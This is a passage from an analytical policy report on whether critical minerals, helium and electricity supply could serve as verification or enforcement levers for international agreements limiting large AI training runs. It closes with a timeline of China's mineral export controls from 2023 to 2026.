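# Critical minerals and energy bottlenecks as leverage points for international AI agreements

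## AI agreements and the inputs they could act on

Building and running the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models takes chips, metals, industrial gases and a lot of electricity. Researchers who design international agreements on AI have mostly planned to enforce them through the chips. Other inputs are scarce too, and different countries hold them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, coatings and electronics. Governments list these metals, along with gallium and others, as critical minerals, meaning they are economically or militarily essential and their supply could fail. Power stations and grid connections are also scarce because they take years to build. Drafters of an agreement might therefore ask whether minerals and electricity could help to check that states keep their commitments, or to penalise those that do not.

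### What an agreement might limit

Proposed AI agreements usually target large training runs. In training, a developer builds a model by passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. For the most capable models, this occupies thousands of AI accelerators (chips built for this kind of calculation) for weeks or months. The size of a run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the proposals set a ceiling for a single run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

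Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would complete 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ operations, the ceiling in one of the proposals, in about 29 days. It would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷, so a developer working at that level would use far more chips.

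An agreement can also limit computing capacity. Two of the eight proposals would cap chip production. Two would forbid clusters above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ operations per second in one case and 10²⁰ in the other, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at full speed. The strictest proposal would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The reason to limit capacity is that a state that already owns the chips can break a limit on training within weeks of deciding to.

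Any of these rules needs verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Governments also need this confidence before they sign, because one that is willing to hold back its own AI projects may still refuse if it fears being the only one to hold back. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two tasks: checking that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and checking that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. Minerals and electricity are relevant mainly to the second task.

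Detection alone changes little if nothing follows from it, which is why an agreement also needs enforcement: penalties or rewards that make keeping the agreement the better choice. Consider a state that weighs only costs and benefits. It complies when

p × L > G

where G is what it gains by cheating, L is what it loses if others respond, and p is the probability that they detect the breach and do respond. With p at one in ten, the loss has to exceed ten times the gain. Verification raises p, and a threat to withhold some input would add to L. The two can also meet in the middle. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate with inspectors can itself count as presumptive evidence of a violation, and an AI agreement could attach a penalty to that refusal, which is much easier to establish than a hidden training run.

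### From ore to a running model

The physical chain starts in mines and refineries. Producers turn quartz into purified silicon and then into wafers. Refiners recover small amounts of gallium while turning bauxite into alumina. Copper, rare earths and many other elements are used later in the chain, in wiring, magnets and machinery. A chip factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For the finest layers, it projects patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Between exposures, it etches and coats the wafer, using helium to carry off heat. A packaging plant mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Assemblers put the packages into servers, and the servers into racks.

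From there, the inputs are mostly electrical. A power station feeds a transmission line, transformers step the voltage down, and a cooling plant removes the chips' heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The 29-day run described above would therefore use around 7 gigawatt-hours. After training, the same kind of hardware draws power to serve the model's users.

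Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) places China's strength upstream in the supply chain, in raw and refined materials, and American strength downstream, in chip technology that the United States and its allies control. Chip makers need metals, gases and lithography machines to produce an accelerator, but a finished accelerator needs none of these again and requires a continuous supply of electricity. Refusing gallium to a state today would therefore at most slow the growth of its chip stock months or years from now, while cutting off electricity would stop the chips it already has. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world.

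### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and leverage

Here, a bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits how fast AI computing can grow, regardless of who controls it. A chokepoint is a bottleneck controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to a chosen buyer. Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs. News coverage tends to conflate the three, and the helium shortage of 2026 is a good example of how they differ.

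Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar supplied about 30 per cent of the world's. During the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, which stopped work on 2 March 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers during etching, as a carrier gas and to find leaks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI economy runs on helium*, reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's saw no effective substitute at industrial scale. A physicist told Marketplace, in *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), that neon might replace helium for some uses, at perhaps 10,000 times the cost. Taiwan, home of the most advanced chip factories, was badly exposed to the shortage. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that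 Taiwanese chipmakers got nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

The chip industry coped with the helium shortage better than the supply figures suggest. Moody's put world supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at about 170 million. Losing 30 per cent of that supply would leave about 129 million, roughly a quarter short of demand, which is a severe bottleneck. But Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, had stocks to last until at least June and paid premiums for American gas. By July the United States was the main supplier of noble gases, including helium, to all three of East Asia's big chip-making economies, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). In November a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any company shutting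 a plant. That is thin evidence, and a factory can lose output without closing, so nobody outside the industry really knows how many fewer AI chips were made because of the shortage, though the number may be very small.

Nobody created the shortage to win a concession from AI developers. Iran closed the strait to fight a war, which held back gas bound for all of Qatar's customers, and Qatar lost the sales. Two governments then withheld helium deliberately. St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Russia restricted exports in April to protect its domestic supply. China, a major importer, banned exports in July for the same reason, according to Xinhua's *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes* (2026). Neither government attached a demand, so foreign buyers had no concession to offer and could only wait.

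The aftermath comes closer to a chokepoint. The United States is the world's largest helium producer and now the largest supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Washington could in principle cut off helium to one of them, but it would gain leverage only if it named a condition and the buyer believed that meeting it would restore supply.

In October the US Energy Department added helium, of which the United States was the largest supplier, to its list of critical materials. The list covers substances that serve an essential function in energy technology and face a high risk of disruption. A government's "critical" label therefore marks a possible bottleneck, but it does not establish whether any supplier can use that bottleneck as leverage.

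### Two arguments to test

The case for using an input to enforce an AI agreement has five premises.

1. AI depends on the input: without it, a state cannot build or run large amounts of AI computing.
2. Few states or firms hold the supply.
3. The holders can deny it selectively, cutting off a state that broke the agreement while others go on buying.
4. The target cannot replace it in time, whether from stocks, from other sellers, by smuggling or with a substitute.
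5. The threat is credibly tied to conduct under the agreement: the target expects to lose the input if it cheats and to keep it if it complies.

An input that a state depends on is a bottleneck. It becomes a chokepoint if its supply is also concentrated and can be selectively denied. It provides leverage only if all five conditions hold, in which case the prospect of losing it gives the state a reason to comply. Each condition is a matter of degree, and an input may meet one this year but fail it in three years.

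"In time" means before the offending state benefits from the breach. The example cluster finished its run in 29 days. If the state holds a year's stock of some metal, an embargo imposed when the run begins would not cause a shortage until eleven months after the model exists. The embargo could not stop the run, though the threat of one may still deter a government that cares about next year's chips.

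Credibility is harder to judge because it depends on beliefs on both sides. A supplier that withholds an input loses sales and may injure its own manufacturers, so the target will doubt that it would carry out the threat. The target will also ask whether complying would protect it. If a supplier cuts off the same metal over tariffs one year and over a territorial dispute the next, its customers have little reason to think that good behaviour on AI will keep them supplied, and strong reason to look for another source. The Carnegie Endowment makes this point about China's mineral controls, arguing that China's demonstrated willingness to use them set off a search for alternatives that could gradually weaken its hold. A supplier that wants leverage for an AI agreement may therefore have to give up using the same input in other disputes.

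The case for using an input in verification is shorter.

1. Inspectors or outside observers can measure how much of the input a state obtains or uses.
2. The input is specific to AI, or nearly so, which makes the quantity informative about AI computing and not about smelters or electric cars.
3. The state cannot easily obtain the input unseen.

If these premises hold, a gap between the measured quantity and the AI computing that a state declares is evidence that the state is hiding something. Specificity is the premise most likely to fail. If AI hardware accounts for 1 per cent of a country's consumption of a metal, and the country's statistics are accurate to within 5 per cent, the country could double its AI hardware and the total would stay within the margin of error.

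An input can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Verification requires only something to measure and access to the measurements, so it can work without a foreign supplier. Enforcement can use an input that is not specific to AI, though a penalty that also shuts hospitals or car plants is harder to impose and defend.

### Observing a network and denying it

Political scientists have drawn a similar distinction between monitoring and cutting off access. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global networks of finance, information and production run through a few hubs, partly because each new user gains by joining the network that others already use. A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few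 people at the centre could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Farrell and Newman conclude from their two main cases, SWIFT and the internet, that a state with a central position in a network also needs the laws and agencies to exploit it, and that where several states share the hubs, they have to act together. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could obtain its records and cut others off from it. On the internet, US agencies could compel American technology companies to hand over data about foreigners, but no domestic institution had the power to make those companies exclude another state.

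The panopticon effect corresponds to verification and the chokepoint effect to enforcement. Unlike spying through a hub, however, treaty verification usually depends on some consent from the states being watched. The same instrument can serve both verification and enforcement. When China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, its officials used them to map where the metals went before they banned anything, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

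There are two reasons to be careful in applying the theory to minerals and electricity. First, Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets that have many sellers and need no shared network, such as oil, which they note has no single point of control. Second, they distinguish hubs from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one country relies on another for a good and has no substitute supplier. A metal that only one country refines looks more like bilateral dependence. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with thousands of other banks, so SWIFT's rivals struggle to win customers one by one, whereas a new refinery can start with a single customer. This is some reason to expect mineral chokepoints to erode sooner than financial ones, provided somebody pays for the new refinery.

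Cutting off another actor's supply also does not guarantee getting one's way. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the "bargaining advantage" that an actor gains from its position in a network. Russia and China gained more helium for themselves in 2026, but it is hard to see what bargain this advanced.

### Chips as the benchmark

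Advanced chips are the benchmark for comparing other inputs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV lithography machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from this that, in the worst case, governments could halt the production of new AI chips. Several governments would have to act, since no single country has jurisdiction over all these firms.

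Dependence on chips and the concentration of their supply are thus about as high as they get, and the United States has shown since 2022 that it can deny chips and chip-making tools to one country while selling them to others. It is less clear that a country cut off in this way can't find replacements. In early 2025 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the controls had delayed China's development of cutting-edge AI but not halted it. Chinese firms had stockpiled equipment before the rules took effect, bought through shell companies and worked harder on domestic supply.

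The chip controls are not tied to China's conduct. American officials wrote them to preserve a technological lead, and no agreement limits AI training, so China cannot regain access to chips by complying with one. Under present policy, even the chokepoint in chips does not yet provide leverage over AI rules.

Chips are better suited to verification because inspectors can count them and accelerators have few uses outside AI. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and a developer could split one into many small sites that train a single model together.

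An agreement would have difficulty accounting for chips that already exist. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner but identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace much of the remainder but still leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Tracking new chips from the factory would not locate these chips, and an embargo on the minerals used to make them would not affect them, but they still need electricity to run.

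### What the existing proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison of eight proposals shows that drafters have made little use of inputs other than chips. The proposals contain eleven kinds of measure to keep new hardware out of unmonitored hands. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production. Other measures include inspections of chip factories, export controls on chips, action against smuggling and limits on foreign access to cloud computing. Two proposals include export controls on chip-making equipment, which is the furthest any of them reaches up the supply chain. None of the eleven kinds of measure covers minerals, transformers, turbines or other power equipment.

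To find hidden facilities, five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption and six include satellite surveillance, but power monitoring quickly becomes less effective for sites that draw much less than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also give power a last-resort role in the regime they take as their model. When every chip is in a monitored facility, an operator can shut down the whole facility from a single point, but this works only while the host state lets the inspectors stay.

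Minerals are absent partly because Koopmanschap and Barten selected proposals with detailed technical measures for controlling hardware and left out those mainly about institutions. They also stop at detection and do not ask what response would deter a violation. Scher and Thiergart likewise put enforcement outside their scope, and a mineral embargo would be a form of enforcement. Drafters may also have considered minerals and seen no use for them. Scher and Thiergart's reasons for tracking chips include that chips are close to the activity an agreement would regulate and that their supply chain is narrow, while many production steps separate a shipment of gallium from a training run.

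## How much frontier AI depends on critical minerals

A government can use a mineral to penalise a breach of an AI agreement only if AI computing depends on that mineral. Some minerals go into the product itself, like the copper in a server. Others go into the machines that make or power the product, like the magnets in a lithography machine or the coating on a turbine blade. Withholding copper would delay the next batch of servers, but if a government withheld magnets, factories could keep printing chips on the lithography machines they already had, and only new machines would be delayed.

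### Inside the server

AI processors contain little rare material. Their circuits are silicon, although FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) wrongly describes training as requiring thousands of processors that contain gallium arsenide, a compound of gallium and arsenic. Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all plan to stay with silicon. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese-language models, estimates the metal used to train them by assigning each training run a share of the Nvidia A100 accelerators it occupied. The total for ten runs was 307 grams of copper, 10 grams of iron and 3 grams of silicon. Much of the copper was in the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat off the chip.

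Gallium matters more in the power supply. The grid delivers alternating current at thousands of volts and a processor runs on direct current at about one volt, so the power passes through several converters, which switch the current on and off very quickly. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and lose less energy as heat. According to *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026), this can reduce the need for cooling and save space in the rack.

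A designer who could not get gallium nitride could go back to silicon or use silicon carbide, neither of which contains gallium. TechInsights' *Power semiconductor for datacenter power distribution* (2026) reports that data centres are adopting both gallium nitride and silicon carbide. The main loss would be in efficiency. If the converters at a 1-gigawatt site wasted one percentage point more of the incoming power, the site would lose 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The change would also take time. Even a nominally equivalent transistor from another supplier may need different control circuits and a different layout, and the manufacturer then has to retest the whole converter.

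Servers in a large cluster exchange data as light. Lasers made of gallium arsenide or indium phosphide turn electrical signals into pulses of light, which travel through glass fibres. Manufacturers add germanium to the core of a fibre because it bends light back towards the centre. In the US Geological Survey's yearly report *Germanium*, Tolcin (2026) puts fibre optics first among American uses of the metal. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists high-performance fibre among the uses of germanium with few substitutes. At the speeds AI clusters need, copper cable can replace fibre only over a few metres. Installed fibre needs no more germanium, so a shortage would affect new clusters but not existing ones.

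Servers use rare earths mainly in magnets. Hard disks use these magnets to move the arm that reads the data, and many cooling fans have them in their motors. Both uses have workable alternatives. Solid-state drives store data without magnets but cost more per unit of storage, and manufacturers can build fan motors without rare earths if they accept bulkier or less efficient ones.

### In the machines that make chips

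The magnets in chip-making equipment are harder to replace. An EUV lithography machine uses magnetic motors to move a wafer at high speed and position it to within nanometres. Weaker magnets would make the stage that carries the wafer heavier or slower, and the manufacturer would have to redesign the machine around it. In October 2025 China announced that foreign firms would need its approval to ship goods containing even traces of its rare earths. A person familiar with ASML told The Japan Times that the rules might delay the company's shipments by weeks. China suspended the rules a month later, so the estimate was never tested. A delay of weeks would be modest for a machine that chip makers order long in advance, but a refusal to license any magnets at all would be more serious.

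Yttrium, also a rare earth, protects the machines that etch chips. These machines fill a chamber with plasma, an electrically charged gas that eats into the silicon wafer and also attacks the chamber's walls. Equipment makers coat the walls with yttrium oxide, which resists the plasma. Aluminium oxide also works, but it wears faster and sheds particles that ruin chips. Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026) finds that no other element directly replaces yttrium in most electronics uses.

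Yttrium comes closest to being a mineral that chip production uses up continuously, because chamber parts containing yttrium wear out and chip factories have to replace or recoat them regularly. Magnets in installed machines last for years. An embargo on magnets would therefore limit the number of new factories, while an embargo on yttrium could eventually reduce the output of existing ones.

Chip factories also use rare earths as chemicals, including cerium oxide for polishing wafers. Cerium is the least worrying rare earth. It cost $1.71 a kilogram in 2025, compared with $73 for neodymium, the main magnet metal (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*).

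### In power plants and the grid

Yttrium is also used in gas turbines that power data centres. The turbines run hotter than their metal blades could withstand, so manufacturers coat the blades with zirconia, a ceramic that conducts heat poorly. Pure zirconia changes its crystal structure as it heats and cools, which would crack the coating. Adding a little yttrium oxide prevents this. Calcium or magnesium oxide can also stabilise zirconia, but the result is generally less tough, which is a serious drawback on a blade that spins thousands of times a minute.

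*The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) connects this coating to the AI boom. Many local grids cannot deliver the power that large AI sites need, so developers are building their own gas plants, and turbine makers already have long order books. A shortage of yttrium had already pushed up prices outside China. Turbine makers had some protection, as GE Vernova's chief executive said the company's yttrium stocks would last into 2026 (IBS Electronics, *GE Vernova and Washington Move to Secure Yttrium Supply*, 2025).

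Scandium is an extreme case. Bloom Energy, an American company, sells fuel cells that turn natural gas into electricity without burning it, and data centres buy them as an alternative to turbines. The Modern War Institute at West Point estimates that a typical 100-kilowatt unit contains 13 to 15 kilograms of scandium oxide and that Bloom accounts for about 74 per cent of world scandium consumption. A gigawatt of these fuel cells would take 10,000 units, containing 130 to 150 tonnes of the oxide. The world produced about 80 tonnes in 2025 (Johnston 2026, *Scandium*), enough for roughly 530 to 620 megawatts. A government that withheld scandium could do great damage to Bloom but very little to AI, because operators who can't get fuel cells can buy turbines, engines or grid power.

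Copper, by contrast, is used in enormous quantities and has many suppliers. Generators, transformers, cables and cooling equipment all contain it. Home's *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* cites S&P Global figures of 21 tonnes per megawatt for a cryptocurrency data centre and 47 tonnes for an AI training centre in China. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables and much electrical equipment, though an aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current.

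*AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, argues that power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity will constrain AI more than the minerals in its chips. The researchers base this on a model of demand for 20 materials up to 2035, which they describe in *Mineral demand from AI data centers* (2026). The model assigns a quantity of each mineral to every component, with separate figures for training sites, sites that serve users and older data centres. According to Metal Radar's *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers*, copper makes up 82 to 83 per cent of the total mass, and 64 per cent of that copper is used in the grid. Grid copper therefore accounts for just over half of the total mass in the model.

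Tonnage is a poor guide to what an embargo could stop, since a data centre may need thousands of tonnes of copper and still be able to buy them on the open market. The Payne model separates bulk tonnage from the availability of processed forms, and attributes the supply risk to the processing of particular minerals. For example, iron is abundant, but few mills make the grain-oriented steel used in transformer cores. On this reading, the Payne argument is mostly about bottlenecks in factories, and an exporter of raw minerals may control none of them.

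### China's share at each stage

The latest figures from the US Geological Survey and the IEA show China's share of each supply chain. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) attributes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium to China. For the rare earths used in magnets, the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026) shows China's share rising from mine to finished magnet. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) shows that China refines far more copper than it mines. China's share of germanium is the least certain, because most producers do not publish their output. FP Analytics gives China 60 per cent of refining, while Business Standard (2025) reports a finding of more than 75 per cent of refining capacity.

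| Material | China's share of mining or primary output | China's share of later stages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% | Over 90% of refining | Schnebele; IEA |
| Germanium | Largest producer, no reliable world total | 60% to over 75% of refining | Tolcin; FP Analytics; Business Standard |
| Rare earths for magnets | About 60% | Over 90% of refining, almost 95% of permanent magnets | IEA |
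| All rare earths | 69% | Over 90% of refining | Johnston; IEA |
| Yttrium | Most, with a significant share from Burma | Source of nearly all US imports, directly or as processed ore | Johnston |
| Scandium | Largest producer, no share given | Japan refines material from the Philippines | Johnston |
| Copper | 8% | 48% of refining | Flanagan |

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, uses an index to show the same pattern of concentration by country. Its scores are consistent with summing the squares of each country's percentage share, which would give a monopoly 10,000. Gallium scores 9,804, rare-earth mining 5,054 and copper mining 1,206. Copper, the material AI uses most, is therefore the least concentrated of the three.

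National shares can also understate dependence. As Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points out, Chinese customs data include magnets shipped as separate parts but not those inside finished goods. An American firm that buys a motor from Mexico may not know that the magnet inside is Chinese.

Almost all of this dependence is one-sided. China could withhold gallium or magnets from the United States and its allies, but they have little of either to withhold from China. Copper is the only material in the table for which China relies heavily on foreign mines, and no small group of governments controls those mines.

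### A worked example

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites 0.7 to 5 grams of rare-earth metal for a standard rack server, all of it in hard-disk magnets. The estimate is not specific to AI servers, for which data are scarce. The calculation for a year's construction of AI data centres uses the top of this range and four further assumptions.

1. A 1-gigawatt site holds a million H100-equivalents, at the rate of 1 kilowatt each used earlier for a 10-megawatt facility.
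2. Each server holds four accelerators, the low end of the usual four to eight, which gives 250,000 servers per site.
3. The world builds 24 gigawatts of data centres a year. Lux Research's aggressive scenario has 120 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, spread here evenly over five years.
4. All of that capacity is for AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts AI-dedicated facilities at only about 25 per cent today, so this overstates the demand.

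The yearly requirement is then

250,000 servers × 5 g × 24 sites = 30 tonnes

World mines produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, measured as oxides. The servers would use less than 0.01 per cent of that, even after their metal content is converted to oxide, which adds about a sixth to the weight. Only some rare earths are useful in magnets, but even if those made up just a tenth of production, the servers would use less than 0.1 per cent of them.

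The IEA's own estimate is much higher. In 2025 it projected that data-centre growth in 2030 would require 3 per cent of 2024 world demand for rare earths, 2 per cent of that for copper and 11 per cent of that for gallium, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. The rare-earth figure would be tens or hundreds of times 30 tonnes, depending on which rare earths the agency counted. Magnets in fans, pumps and other building equipment may explain part of the gap.

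Estimates for silicon differ just as widely. Lux estimates 30 tonnes per gigawatt, or 720 tonnes a year at the assumed rate of building, while the IEA's figure for 2030 is 75,000 tonnes. The analysts are evidently counting different things, so it would be a mistake to rely too heavily on any one of these estimates.

Estimates for copper agree more closely. At 21 tonnes per megawatt, 24 gigawatts of capacity would take about 0.5 million tonnes, almost exactly the IEA's figure for 2030. At 47 tonnes per megawatt, it would take 1.1 million tonnes, or 4 per cent of the 29 million tonnes that refineries produced in 2025.

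Data centres' gallium needs look manageable next to world output, but they are roughly ten times what primary producers outside China make. World primary output in 2024 was 848 tonnes. If demand was about the same, the IEA's 11 per cent comes to some 93 tonnes a year. Primary producers outside China, in Japan and Russia, made only about 9 tonnes in 2025, and the United States consumed 19. Without Chinese gallium, recycled metal and a return to silicon in power supplies would close some of the gap.

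### Do small quantities protect AI?

Quantities this small support two opposite conclusions. One is that AI is easy to shield from shortages, because its builders can outbid other users or draw on stockpiles. Gallium's small share of building costs supports this view. Gallium reached a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China in April 2026, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. If 93 tonnes were spread over 24 gigawatts, each 1-gigawatt site would need just under 4 tonnes, worth about $7 million at that price. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build. Gallium would be about 0.02 per cent of the lower figure, and a further tenfold price rise would take it to 0.2 per cent. Few carmakers or phone makers could match what such a buyer would pay.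 Latitude Media likewise expects data centres, being "flush with cash", to outcompete the energy industry for resources, at least in the short term.

Stocks are easy to hold for the same reason. Thirty tonnes of magnet metal would fit in a few shipping containers.

The opposing view is that a shortage of even a tiny amount of a mineral can halt production of an expensive machine. Analysts at the bank Barclays called mineral dependencies the "true linchpin" of the AI supply chain, as Axios' *AI development's other challenge besides power* (2025) reports. The best evidence comes from carmakers. Rare earths account for less than 1 per cent of a car's value, and a tripling of their price would add only 0.1 per cent to its cost, according to the IEA. Yet when China restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut production or halt it for a time because they could not get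 parts, even though they could easily have paid more for them. The IEA also estimates that fully enforced rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, across cars, electronics, defence and energy. This figure is the value of the output exposed, not a forecast of losses.

A simple inequality helps to reconcile the two views. If a manufacturer needs *a* grams of a mineral for each machine and can obtain *S* grams a year, the number of machines *N* that it can build is limited by

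N ≤ S / a

The formula does not include the mineral's price. When *a* is small, a small supply is enough for many servers. For example, at 5 grams per server, one kilogram of rare earths is enough for 200 servers. But if *S* is zero, *N* is also zero, however small *a* is. Needing only a small quantity per server therefore protects a buyer against a partial shortage, but not against a complete cut-off that outlasts the buyer's stocks.

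Cutting off AI builders' gallium completely is hard because they need so little of it. If an eighth of China's gallium reached them through third countries, it would cover their whole estimated need. Paying high prices would help them get it, since smugglers respond to prices as other sellers do.

Two things weaken this protection. First, buyers cannot pay for priority if governments allocate the supply. Many military systems use gallium chips for which Schnebele finds no effective substitute, and CSIS's *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* describes American programmes to fit them to warships. In a severe shortage, the US government might well direct gallium to the armed forces first. Second, buyers need the mineral in a particular form. ASML needs finished magnets that meet its specifications, so smuggled rare-earth oxide would be no use to it, and China makes almost 95 per cent of the world's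 permanent magnets. The IEA knows of only one supplier outside China of the equipment for a key process that improves magnet performance.

Lux Research concludes that mineral shortages will not hinder new data centres, even if capacity doubles to 240 gigawatts by 2030, because the centres would need 10 per cent or less of annual world production of nearly every material they use. It expects delays from local opposition and slow grid connections instead. Lux counted the materials in computing hardware but left out electrical infrastructure, which is where the Payne researchers see the exposure, so the two disagree less than they appear to. Comparing demand with world production also shows only whether enough of a mineral exists, not whether buyers can get it. Lux does rate the supply risk for rare earths as high, and its forecast depends on China continuing to sell, or on buyers finding the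 small amounts they need elsewhere.

Supply could also tighten without an embargo. Red Line, a research group that studies the geopolitics of AI, calls AI computing's exposure to rare earths "critical but tiny" and sees more risk in China's own demand for them. If Chinese demand from electric cars and robots grows by 10 to 12 per cent a year while refining elsewhere lags, China will have less to export whatever its policy. Foreign AI builders would then face a shortage even if they complied with an agreement.

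## What China's mineral export controls did from 2023 to 2026

AI builders need so little gallium or rare-earth metal that a government trying to penalise a state by withholding these minerals has to stop nearly all sales to that state while still selling to other customers. China has tried this since 2023, first against the United States and later against Japan, and trade statistics can show how far it succeeded.

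### How a Chinese export licence works

Most of China's controls are licensing rules, not bans. Once the government puts a material on a control list, an exporter needs a permit from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to sell it abroad. A Chinese seller of yttrium oxide goes through roughly these steps.

1. The seller checks whether the product is on the list. Its form matters as much as the element in it. Yttrium oxide needs a permit, but exporters can ship some finished coating powders containing yttrium without one, according to 虎嗅网's *比中国贵125倍，欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.
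2. The seller finds out who will finally use the material. Under the rare-earth rules of April 2025, exporters have to declare the end user before shipment, as the Center on Global Energy Policy notes.
3. The seller submits the application and supporting papers to MOFCOM.
4. Officials check the user and the purpose against their rules and lists of restricted companies. They can approve the sale, refuse it or leave the application pending.
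5. With a permit, the seller declares the goods to customs and ships them.

Officials can therefore withhold supplies from a single buyer without announcing it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a deliberate restriction from a backlog. The EU's trade commissioner reported that China approved half of licence applications in October 2025 and that officials had more paperwork than they could process. By early December, EU officials put the approval rate at about 75 per cent, according to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026), a study of Chinese customs data for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert.

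China also began issuing general licences that December. They last a year, favour established buyers and specify a volume for each customer. The fixed volume leaves customers little to pass on to anyone China wants to exclude.

虎嗅网 reports that some Chinese suppliers are reluctant to ship even when they hold permits, because they fear that a customer will resell the goods to a restricted user.

### From gallium to rare earths

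In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country. In December 2024, it issued a notice that applied only to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for tighter American controls on chip technology, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The notice banned sales of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also generally banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and tightened reviews of graphite sales.

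In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, and it applies to exports to all countries.

On 9 October 2025 China announced a much larger package of controls. It added five more rare earths, refining technology, industrial diamonds and battery technology, and included a rule on goods made abroad. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) then suspended six notices from the October package for a year. China separately suspended the general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States.

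Both suspensions expired in November 2026, and China renewed each for only two months. The pause on the October package lasts until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause on the gallium ban lasts until 27 January, and the ban on exports to American military users stays in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

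| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use sales to US military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Six notices, including the rule on foreign-made goods | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
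| January 2026 | Tighter controls on dual-use sales to Japan | In force |

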